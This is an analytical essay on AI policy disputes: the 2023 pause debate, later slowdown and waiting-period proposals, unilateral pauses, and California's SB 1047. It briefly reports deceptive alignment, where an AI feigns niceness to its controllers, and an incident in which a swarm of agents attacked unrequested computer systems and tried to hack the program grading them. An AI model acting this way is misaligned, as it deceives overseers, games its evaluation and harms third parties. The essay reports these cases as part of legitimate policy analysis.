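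An analyst can easily be fooled by a condition that sounds open-minded but that nobody could meet in time. Someone who would support licences "after a proven AI catastrophe" has named evidence that would arrive too late to prevent the catastrophe. People also misjudge their own future reactions, as several concerned participants in the 2023 project did, so the analyst has to compare what they promised with what they do when the evidence arrives.

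### Did it change when the evidence came?

Patel (2026) describes changing his mind in unusual detail in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In an older interview with the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In November, he wrote that he now expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

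Two years before the essay, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models that knew so much about so many fields couldn't connect ideas between them and make discoveries. Models then began to do that in mathematics. In 2024, they could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel also cites METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI.

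The change also shows which of Patel's earlier reasons mattered. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful at work because they learn so poorly, and he still does. He points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Since he kept that premise and changed his conclusion, the premise can't have been enough to support the old conclusion by itself. The old conclusion seems to have also depended on the premise that AI must learn as people do before it can greatly speed up AI research. Patel now thinks AI research is enough like mathematics, with results that a computer can score, for AI to transform it first.

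The evidence may not be the only reason Patel changed his forecast. Patel had spent three months debating the question, and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team helped with the essay. A bold forecast also attracts an audience, which is useful to a podcaster. An analyst can credit Patel for saying what changed and why without treating the change as proof that the new forecast is right.

In the early 2000s, many Dutch parties called the country's policy on integrating immigrants a failure, and parliament appointed a committee of its own members to find out why it had failed. Scholten and van Nispen recount in *Building Bridges Across Frames?* that the committee instead found integration had been a total or partial success, with progress in education and work. Parliament eventually adopted many of the committee's practical recommendations, but leading politicians rejected its main finding.

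Parliament had in effect predicted what the committee would find, and the prediction was wrong. But the politicians may not simply have been ignoring evidence. The committee credited the progress to the people involved, not to the policy, so someone could accept the finding and still call the policy a failure. Critics also objected that the committee had concentrated on jobs and schools and neglected culture and religion. Culture was already central to the public debate, so this objection may well have been sincere. Their sincerity would be easier to judge if they had said before the inquiry which measures would count.

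A party can therefore be right to keep its position if the failed forecast wasn't a crux. The Asterisk essay's case for disclosure rules, for example, still held after its forecast about science failed. Analysts may also disagree about what the evidence was. *Frame multiplicity and policy fiascoes*, by Bovens and 't Hart, found that policy analysts tend to explain the same failed policy in quite different ways, and so draw different lessons from it.

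### When the parties frame the problem differently

Scholten and van Nispen attribute the Dutch quarrel to a conflict of frames, an idea they take from the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön. A frame is a way of seeing a situation that determines what the problem is and which facts matter. In *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, Rein and Schön (1991) describe stubborn controversies, such as those over welfare and nuclear arms, that evidence seldom settles. An election or a bargain may quiet them for a while, but they return in a new form. The parties even "disagree about the nature of their disagreements".

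Rein and Schön think that people inside a frame experience facts, values, theories and interests as one thing. Their view is a serious challenge to any method that sorts premises by type. If one group sees AI policy mainly as a race with China and another sees it mainly as a matter of unfair treatment, they are answering different questions, and a search for a double crux could go on for a long time.

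Their remedy is "frame reflection", in which people make their frames explicit, test them against new evidence and try to see the problem as the others do. Scholten and van Nispen think the Dutch committee should have encouraged this. They distinguish four questions that an evaluation can ask, which for a law on AI audits might be:

1. Did the audits find the faults that the law's supporters promised they would?
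2. Did AI products become safer?
3. What did the law do to the balance of power between companies and government?
4. What kind of society does the law assume people want?

The committee mostly kept to the first two kinds of question. Excellent results on the first kind won't persuade someone who opposes audits because of the third.

Still, an analyst can often separate questions that the parties have mixed together. Researchers could study both whether immigrants' jobs and schooling had improved and whether immigrants had adopted Dutch norms. The two sides could accept the findings and continue to disagree about which outcome mattered more. Identifying this disagreement over values is more useful than knowing that the frames conflict. Schön and Rein were also fairly hopeful, and their book *Frame Reflection* (1995) argues that reframing an issue can succeed where an appeal to facts fails.

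### Disagreements too deep to argue about

Fogelin is more pessimistic. He says ordinary arguments work because people share many beliefs and preferences that they never mention. For example, one person plans to pick up the fish last, and another objects that the ice cream will melt. The objection can settle the matter at once because both know the roads and want the ice cream to stay frozen.

A deep disagreement is a clash between what Fogelin calls framework propositions, the basic commitments that people argue from. His main example is racial quotas. Opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, and supporters assume that groups can have them too. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about quotas. Stating these assumptions openly may not help, because each belongs to a whole system of beliefs and habits that support one another.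 Fogelin concludes that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, which leaves only persuasion.

Bostrom's calculation about when to launch a superintelligence may be the closest case in AI policy. It raises the question of whether people who don't exist yet have a claim on us. That is also a question about who counts morally, and no discovery about AI would answer it.

Other philosophers have resisted Fogelin's conclusion. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replies that shared beliefs often result from an argument rather than precede it. Two people can find weaknesses in their own views, revise them and sometimes reach a position both can accept, at least for a time. Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, adds that two people can resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgement. For example, if they consult equally good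 encyclopedias that name different winners of the 1955 World Series, neither should insist on their own answer.

Feldman's answer works better for beliefs than for policy, because a legislator who suspends judgement about future generations still has to vote. Henderson (2020) argues that the answer also addresses only one reading of Fogelin, and that another reading concerns the common ground that argument needs.

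In *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, Adams points out that a dispute can be impossible to settle without being deep. For example, people who disagree about who killed President Kennedy mostly agree on what would count as proof, but they can't get it. Much of the disagreement about AI risk in 2100 is similar, because both camps know what a catastrophe would be but can't yet see whether one is coming.

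Adams also argues that nobody can know that a disagreement is deep until they have tried arguing from everything the two sides share. For example, one family member may think that removing a feeding tube is always wrong, and another that it is sometimes merciful. Both may still accept that the patient's best interests should decide, and they can only learn whether that principle helps by arguing from it. An analyst who has compared some position papers and found no crux should therefore report only that they found none in those papers, not that reasoning cannot resolve the dispute.

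People may reach a sensible outcome even when no argument can settle their disagreement. Turner and Wright separate Fogelin's modest claim, that argument can't resolve some disputes, from his radical claim, that no rational means can resolve them. Two parties who will never agree on what we owe future people could still have good reasons to accept the same safety test.

### A motive doesn't settle a claim

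An analyst who uses these checks a lot may start to explain every position by the interests of the people who hold it. This is easy because almost everyone in AI policy has interests. Companies want sales, safety researchers want grants, and campaigners want members. But an explanation that fits every party equally well doesn't help the analyst decide which of them is right.

People with a stake in a dispute are often right. Patel complains that AI companies publish mathematical results to create excitement about their next models. That may well be their motive, but the proofs are still correct.

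The Dutch committee ran into this problem too. It had relied on a research institute, and critics said the institute's experts had helped make the policy they were now judging. That was a good reason for somebody else to check the institute's work, but it didn't show that immigrants' schooling had failed to improve. Fogelin reasonably says that anyone who calls an opponent biased has to show which facts the opponent suppressed.

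Suppose Karim's association pays for a study which finds that licences would force forty start-ups to close. The association's motive is a reason to read the study's assumptions closely. If the assumptions are sound, the closures are a real drawback of the bill, and Ruth has to address them even if the association would have opposed licences anyway.

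## What did the disputes over pausing AI turn on?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no pause followed. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum about whether anyone should push for a pause, and Scott Alexander summarized it in *Pause For Thought* (2023).

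According to Alexander, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They still disagreed about what a pause was, whether one was possible, and whether it would make things better.

### Five proposals with one name

Alexander sorted the positions into five groups.

| Position | What stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Training of the largest models | After six months, or some other fixed period |
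| Surgical pause | The same, but only just before AI becomes dangerous | When rivals have nearly caught up |
| Regulatory pause | The same, starting now | When a regulator exists that can vet new models |
| Total stop | All development of more advanced AI | Not for decades, if it holds |
| No pause | Nothing | |

The letter had asked for a simple six-month pause. Many of the debaters had signed it, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend that pause. Alexander called it a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for one of the stronger or subtler positions. The companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, and when the pause ended the danger would be the same, but chips would be faster and rivals would be closer. An analyst who had counted each signature as a demand for a six-month pause would have misread most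 of the signatories in this debate.

Supporters of a surgical pause want to delay the pause until AI is about to become dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. If the West were two years ahead of China at that point, it could pause for just under two years and still be ahead. But nobody may know when that point has come or how long the lead is.

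David Manheim proposed a regulatory pause in which an agency like the one that approves American medicines would approve small models with little scrutiny and test the largest ones, for instance by asking them to hack computers or copy themselves. Alexander pointed out that regulators tend to be too cautious. American nuclear regulators have prevented major accidents since 1975, partly by blocking nearly all new power stations. That trade-off is bad if the main risk from AI is spam, but reasonable if AI could kill everyone.

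Others, such as Rob Bensinger, wanted a total stop. Their case depends on the forecast that testing might not prevent a disaster, because an AI could deceive the regulator or be dangerous even inside the laboratory testing it. An approval agency would then only postpone the disaster.

### What the debaters disagreed about

Nora Belrose argued against any pause, partly because alignment seemed to be going well. Developers had taught language models to refuse racist requests, for example. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes replied that the same training could produce deceptive alignment, in which an AI says nice things to the people who control it while pursuing other goals. Both theories predict a polite chatbot, so the evidence of polite chatbots left the disagreement unresolved.

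A pause might also lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ended, which the debaters called a compute overhang. AI improves because people find better algorithms and because chips get cheaper. A ban on large training runs would slightly slow the work on algorithms but wouldn't slow the fall in chip prices. If the price of computing power halves every two years, then after a four-year pause each company could afford a training run four times as large as before, and would make several steps of progress at once. Gradual progress gives engineers a chance to find faults in weaker systems first. But researchers would also have had four more years to work on alignment. How much they could do depends on whether the models they already had were good enough to learn from. The few alignment researchers Alexander had asked said that GPT-4 still kept them busy.

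Gerald Monroe and Manheim disagreed about whether rivals would comply with a pause, and they drew opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Monroe noted that many countries had built them, while Manheim noted that fewer had done so than would have without treaties. Manheim also cited the successful bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy ozone. The two could agree on which countries have nuclear weapons and still disagree, because Monroe was comparing the present with a world where the ban had worked perfectly, and Manheim with a world where nobody had tried one. Monroe's comparison is the right one for an AI pause if a single defector can defeat its purpose, and Manheim's is right if each year of delay is valuable.

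One exchange under Belrose's essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), raised a good causal question, though it seemed to be about whether Belrose had misrepresented the case for a pause. A critic said that a pause was meant as a stop-gap, to allow time for stronger international rules. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't ensure a global agreement, and asked whether a pause would be worse than nothing without one.

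In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that a pause might last much longer than its supporters wanted, as supposedly temporary bans on genetic engineering had. Alexander doubted that governments would build the police state needed to hold back AI forever, but admitted that California had more or less banned new housing without a police state. Barnett replied that a ban on AI, unlike a ban on housing, can't tolerate exceptions, because it fails if somebody can train the model in Switzerland.

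Then there is the cost of waiting. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance that within 100 years people would be dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or their societies collapsing. These figures imply a limit on how long a pause can be worth it. Suppose the 50% is spread evenly over the century, collapse is as bad as extinction, and safe AI would remove both dangers:

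- A five-year pause carries a 3.4% risk of its own, so it pays if it cuts the risk from AI from 20% to below about 17%.
- A thirty-year pause carries a 19% risk, so it pays only if it cuts the risk from AI to below about 1.5%.

Alexander expects these other troubles to take a few generations, which further reduces the downside of a short pause. Someone can therefore consistently favour a short pause and fear a long one.

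### What the debate got right, and whom it left out

Alexander complained that most authors "posted their manifesto and went home." People were much keener to argue about a pause than to define one. According to the index in EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, Belrose's essay drew 167 comments, while Manheim's essay on what a pause would involve drew ten.

Manheim, whose conclusions Alexander quotes at length, was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been, since many opponents were opposing something that supporters didn't want. He also publicly changed his mind on several points, which few people in these disputes do. Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, and Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He credited Belrose with showing that the vast majority of the differences were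 about predictions, not values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and most pessimists seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe. Manheim therefore expected the two sides to agree eventually, as the evidence came in.

The exercise did replace the useless question of whether someone supports a pause with several more useful ones. Manheim and Bensinger would have given the same answer to that question, although they disagree about whether a regulator could ever approve a dangerous model safely. The exercise also showed that the most famous proposal had no defenders, which nobody could have learned by counting signatures.

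But the finding about values is weaker than it looks, because the organisers had largely chosen people who already agreed about what was at stake. Alexander describes the participants as forecasters, activists against existential risk, and long-termists, who think that the distant future matters enormously. We should expect such a group to differ mostly over predictions. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could accept all their probabilities and still want AI much sooner, as Bostrom's calculation shows. One exception among the participants was Quintin Pope, who thought the biggest danger was that AI would concentrate power in the hands of dictators or corporations, and would have supported rules that helped small laboratories catch up. Alexander found this hard to place among the five positions on a pause, because Pope was mainly concerned with who would control AI.

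The participants may have agreed less about the danger than Alexander thought. Manheim was very surprised when people who expected AI to be aligned by default disputed the claim that it might be unsafe. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests against AI, told Alexander that the distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one came from opponents. She wrote that most campaigners wanted a long pause that would give alignment or regulation a chance to succeed, and keep people alive if neither did.

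### From a pause to a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

These conditions answer the complaint that nothing will have changed after six months. They do less to address Barnett's worry, since a ban that depends on scientific agreement could last as long as scientists disagree. The threshold is also vaguer, because a company knows whether it is training something bigger than GPT-4 but may not know which training run will produce a superintelligence. Barnett correctly predicted in 2023 that people would call for more and stricter regulation as AI improved, and that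 some ideas that seemed absurd then would become mainstream.

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, was asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some other large AI companies soon joined the call.

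Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026. The case for a surgical pause relies on the same reasoning. So did Belrose, whose premise that alignment researchers need advanced models to work with was one of the main arguments against a pause in 2023. Anyone who held that premise then should have expected its implications to change as the models improved.

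However, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. He also announced there that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) called this a delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, while a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym was titled *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Whichever word is used, nobody disputes that Anthropic put off pretraining one model while its other research continued.

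In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates from the project's modelling that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The modellers also looked at a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90.

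| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect than delaying a single training run because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself. While one training run is delayed, researchers go on finding better methods. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland suspects that two to three days is slightly too low. For the longer wait, the modellers also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

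Amodei, on the other hand, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since Anthropic may have given up six weeks of a commercial lead but postponed the danger by only a couple of days. Amodei also gave a different purpose for the delay, which was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

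One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and had other uses for its chips until the next. Another thought somebody would blow the whistle on such a public trick. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether this happened. The independent evaluators Anthropic has begun to let into the company might be able to, which is a good reason to want them.

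### A year or two, or many years

Lifland and Amodei both want companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to mandatory outside tests, and give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They disagree about pausing. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then make a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that fails and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

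Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies couldn't build AI safely. Few executives say so plainly what would change their position. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risk very small. Amodei also doesn't specify a test result that would make Anthropic stop, so outsiders will find it hard to hold the company to its promise.

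Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei over whether to rely on China's cooperation comes from their different views of how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a year or two is enough, America can get much of that time by slowing down while it is ahead and using export controls to extend its lead. If alignment takes ten years, no lead will be long enough, and a treaty with China becomes necessary.

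People who agreed that a treaty was necessary could still disagree about whether one was possible. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects the most common objections to one of the AI Futures Project's plans for a negotiated slowdown, including that America would never do it and that China would never do it.

The length of a pause also affects how much policing it needs. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Belrose had said something similar about treaties in 2023. For a two-year ban, inspectors might need to watch only the largest data centres. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and Alexander expects people will eventually be able to train a powerful AI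 on a laptop. Hodak's objection is much stronger against a ban that has to last that long.

### Should one company stop alone?

In Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (April 2026), a supporter proposes that America and China agree to a pause that each can verify. The opponent answers that America can't pause unilaterally.

By November Alexander was arguing with people on his own side who did want someone to stop unilaterally. He called their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him describing it as the view that companies and countries that take alignment seriously should stop even if they expect everyone else to continue, and that employees should quit. So although the opponent in the satire had misheard the supporter, some people did hold the position the opponent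 thought they had heard.

Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and he objects that a careful company can't help in that case if it has already stopped. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that this attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its work on capabilities, moves those staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if no one follows.

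The difference between the two versions matters a great deal. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined an 80% chance that things go well if a careful company gets there first, and 60% if another company does. Suppose also that a general pause would raise the chance to 95%, and let *r* be the probability that stopping sets one off. A company that stops for good improves the odds only if

0.95*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*) > 0.80,

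which requires *r* to be above 57%. If the company resumes when nobody follows, it loses only part of its lead. Suppose this lowers the chance from 80% to 78%. Then 0.78 replaces 0.60, and *r* needs to be only about 12%. Two people who both put *r* at 30% would give opposite advice about "a unilateral pause" if one had the permanent kind in mind and the other had Irving's. In practice the company would also have to judge whether its rivals had really followed, and they would have every reason to be vague.

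In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) has doubts about any pause by the leading companies. Decker argues that precautions are expensive and that companies can take them only while they have a lead. If the leaders stopped now, the others would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Mechanize, which sponsored the post, may well prefer that nobody pauses, but whether the argument is right depends on how the trailing companies would behave. In the calculation above, Decker would lower the 78% as well as *r*.

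Some people's objections, though, don't depend on *r*. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects to the fallback plan in which the most careful companies race ahead, pause at the last moment and perfect their AI before the rest arrive. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Any company that trusts itself can adopt the plan, and most companies trust themselves. Alexander, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), answered that he would much prefer a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. His answer doesn't settle what to do once bargaining has failed. A better estimate of *r* won't persuade someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone. Manheim found in 2023 that values explained little, but they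 explain more of this dispute, even though nearly everyone in it fears the same disaster.

### Which answers have changed since 2023

The claim that AI will be safe by default, without enforced safety measures, looks less plausible after an incident cited in Amodei's September essay. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

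It doesn't settle what Belrose and her critics were arguing about. When Patel hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil on 27 November, one crux was how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Models have become much better over three years, but there has been almost no progress on that question since Harth and Byrnes discussed it. Manheim had hoped evidence would gradually bring the sides together. Irving disagrees in the title of an essay for Time, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

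Views on how soon a pause would be needed have moved further. In 2023 Alexander was using a forecast that put the technological singularity at about 2040. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano now thinks there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors.

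Erdil told Patel that it was too early to pause. One reason, quoted in the episode's subtitle, was that people still wouldn't understand what is at stake. This applies the surgical argument to the public instead of to researchers, since voters too may learn more from a stronger AI. Erdil thinks there is time to wait because he expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does. Yet by Patel's account the two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that America should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. They could start on the diplomacy together while disagreeing about when to pause, roughly as Alexander had recommended in 2023.

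Some critics still reject the danger itself. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. SE Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, compares AI to physics or biology and attacks the argument that people must ban it because it will almost certainly kill everyone. Gyges may be right that doom isn't nearly certain, but Christiano and Irving want to slow down at about even odds of doom, so their critics have to show that the risk is small.

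Nobody has tested whether a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because no pause has been long enough. The newer proposals change the argument because they would slow progress in algorithms, which a ban on large training runs barely affects. They would impose a waiting period or limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Chips would still get cheaper in the meantime. There is no proof that rivals would comply. America and China's agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents is a little encouraging, but it doesn't limit anyone's training.

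There is no new evidence on whether people could end a pause, and forecasts still differ widely. Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, thinks the world is very unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting AI development. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares the worry to standing in a fire and refusing to let anyone put it out, in case you never get warm again. A LessWrong writer called wolajacy expects the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026). Wolajacy argues that investors' enthusiasm is driving most of the present progress, so a pause would probably scare them off and leave only the slow improvement of chips.

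An ordinary slump in AI investment would show how quickly the money comes back, without anyone having to pause. But a quick recovery might not reconcile Wolajacy and Grace. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, while Grace considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule next to the harm from too little.

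## What did the disputes over AI developers' liability turn on?

Unlike a pause, liability would let companies go on training stronger models, but make them pay for some of the harm those models do.

Suppose a developer could spend $40 million on a safeguard that removes a 5% chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. The law can deal with this developer in three ways:

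- Under negligence, the developer pays for an attack if it failed to take reasonable care. A court might well decide that it should have bought the safeguard. If the safeguard had cost $60 million, the developer could reasonably have gone without it, and the victims would bear the loss.
- Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attack however careful it was.
- Under regulation in advance, the government requires the safeguard and can punish the developer for leaving it out, even if no attack ever happens.

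California's SB 1047 combined rules that applied before any harm occurred with a standard borrowed from negligence law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener rewrote the bill during the dispute, so outsiders can check who changed position when the text changed.

### What the bill said

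The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to anyone who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. These developers had to:

- protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol before training began
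- test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and keep it off the market if an unreasonable risk remained
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that an AI committed with little human oversight. A harm counted only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" it, and supplying information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere wasn't enough.

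Only the state's attorney general could sue over these duties. The attorney general could ask a court at any time to stop a violation, but could seek a fine only if the violation had harmed people or property or was an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also claim damages.

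A developer that had taken reasonable care would have met the bill's central duty even if its model later helped someone kill thousands of people, so that duty did not amount to strict liability.

### False claims and real objections

The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, but the public argument was much less friendly. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't appreciated how toxic the division was.

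One of the best-known claims came from Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. Its letter, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate" misuse of their models. Wiener (2024) correctly replied that this was false, because the bill made it a crime only to lie to the state under oath. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a stronger version of the objection, pointing out that executives would have to swear to their estimates of very uncertain risks and predicting that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger imaginable. Neither version applied after Wiener removed the perjury clause in August.

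The dispute over the "kill switch" was similar. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that few people would build on an open model if its developer might have to shut it down (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). But the shutdown requirement covered only models that the developer controlled, so it didn't apply to copies that other people had downloaded. Open-source developers had a sounder objection to a different clause. It required the original developer to take reasonable care over modified copies too, which is hard once anyone can alter the model.

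Andreessen Horowitz also said the bill would apply to start-ups, many of which had raised well over $100 million. A start-up could raise that much without spending it on training one model. But the firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so the bill could have covered more companies as computing power got cheaper.

Supporters also made mistakes. Wiener wrote on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. Three weeks later, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill let the state seek large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic seems to have been right, because Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, later listed a limit on such penalties among the August changes.

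Some claims then passed from one opponent to the next. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely, a harsh critic of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, writes that Li and several members of Congress made false claims about the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited them when she publicly opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members. Treating each statement as separate evidence would therefore count the same mistakes several times.

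### Who moved when the bill changed

In its July letter, Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety protocols. Before any harm occurred, the state would generally punish companies only for having no protocol or lying about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

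Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table matches the main objections with the changes that Calvin lists in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Objection | Raised by | Change in August | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives could commit perjury by signing safety statements | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | No perjury clause | Existing law on false documents |
| The state could fine a company before any harm | Anthropic | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Court orders before harm |
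| A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have vague powers | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | No new agency | An existing agency would issue guidance and binding rules for auditors |
| Nobody can give "reasonable assurance" that a model is safe | Anthropic | "Reasonable care" instead | Courts would decide what that means |
| Cheap fine-tuning would bring legal duties | Andreessen Horowitz | A permanent $10 million minimum | The original developer stays responsible for cheaper changes |
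| Cloud companies shouldn't have to check customers' identities | Anthropic | None | The whole duty |
| Congress should regulate this, not California | OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo | None | The whole objection |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain and didn't formally endorse the bill. It considered the new text about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Its support was also partial, so its position probably depended on several considerations rather than a single crux. All the changes came at once, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

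Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, praised the amendments but still opposed the bill. They liked its new public reporting rules and whistleblower protections, but the amendments had not addressed any of their objections. They thought that the science of testing AI was too undeveloped to support such a law, and that California couldn't keep out a dangerous model released elsewhere. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

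OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition on the same day that Anthropic softened its position. It argued mainly that national security and competition with China were federal matters, and warned that engineers might leave the state. Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* summarises a press release in which Wiener complained that OpenAI hadn't criticised any specific provision. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing rules about weapons but didn't say what was wrong with the rules.

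The amendments can't show whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one, because they kept SB 1047 a state bill. In its reply to the White House seven months later, OpenAI could have asked for a similar federal law, but it asked for a voluntary partnership and an exemption from state laws. This suggests that OpenAI also disliked mandatory rules, though it may have changed its mind in the meantime.

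Other opponents denied that much had changed. The newsletter From the New World said that Wiener had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division the Board of Frontier Models. The board was not just the Division renamed, since earlier drafts had already included a board to oversee the Division. But the newsletter was partly right, because another agency kept some of the Division's powers. Anthropic's August letter raised the same concern.

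### The governor had other reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

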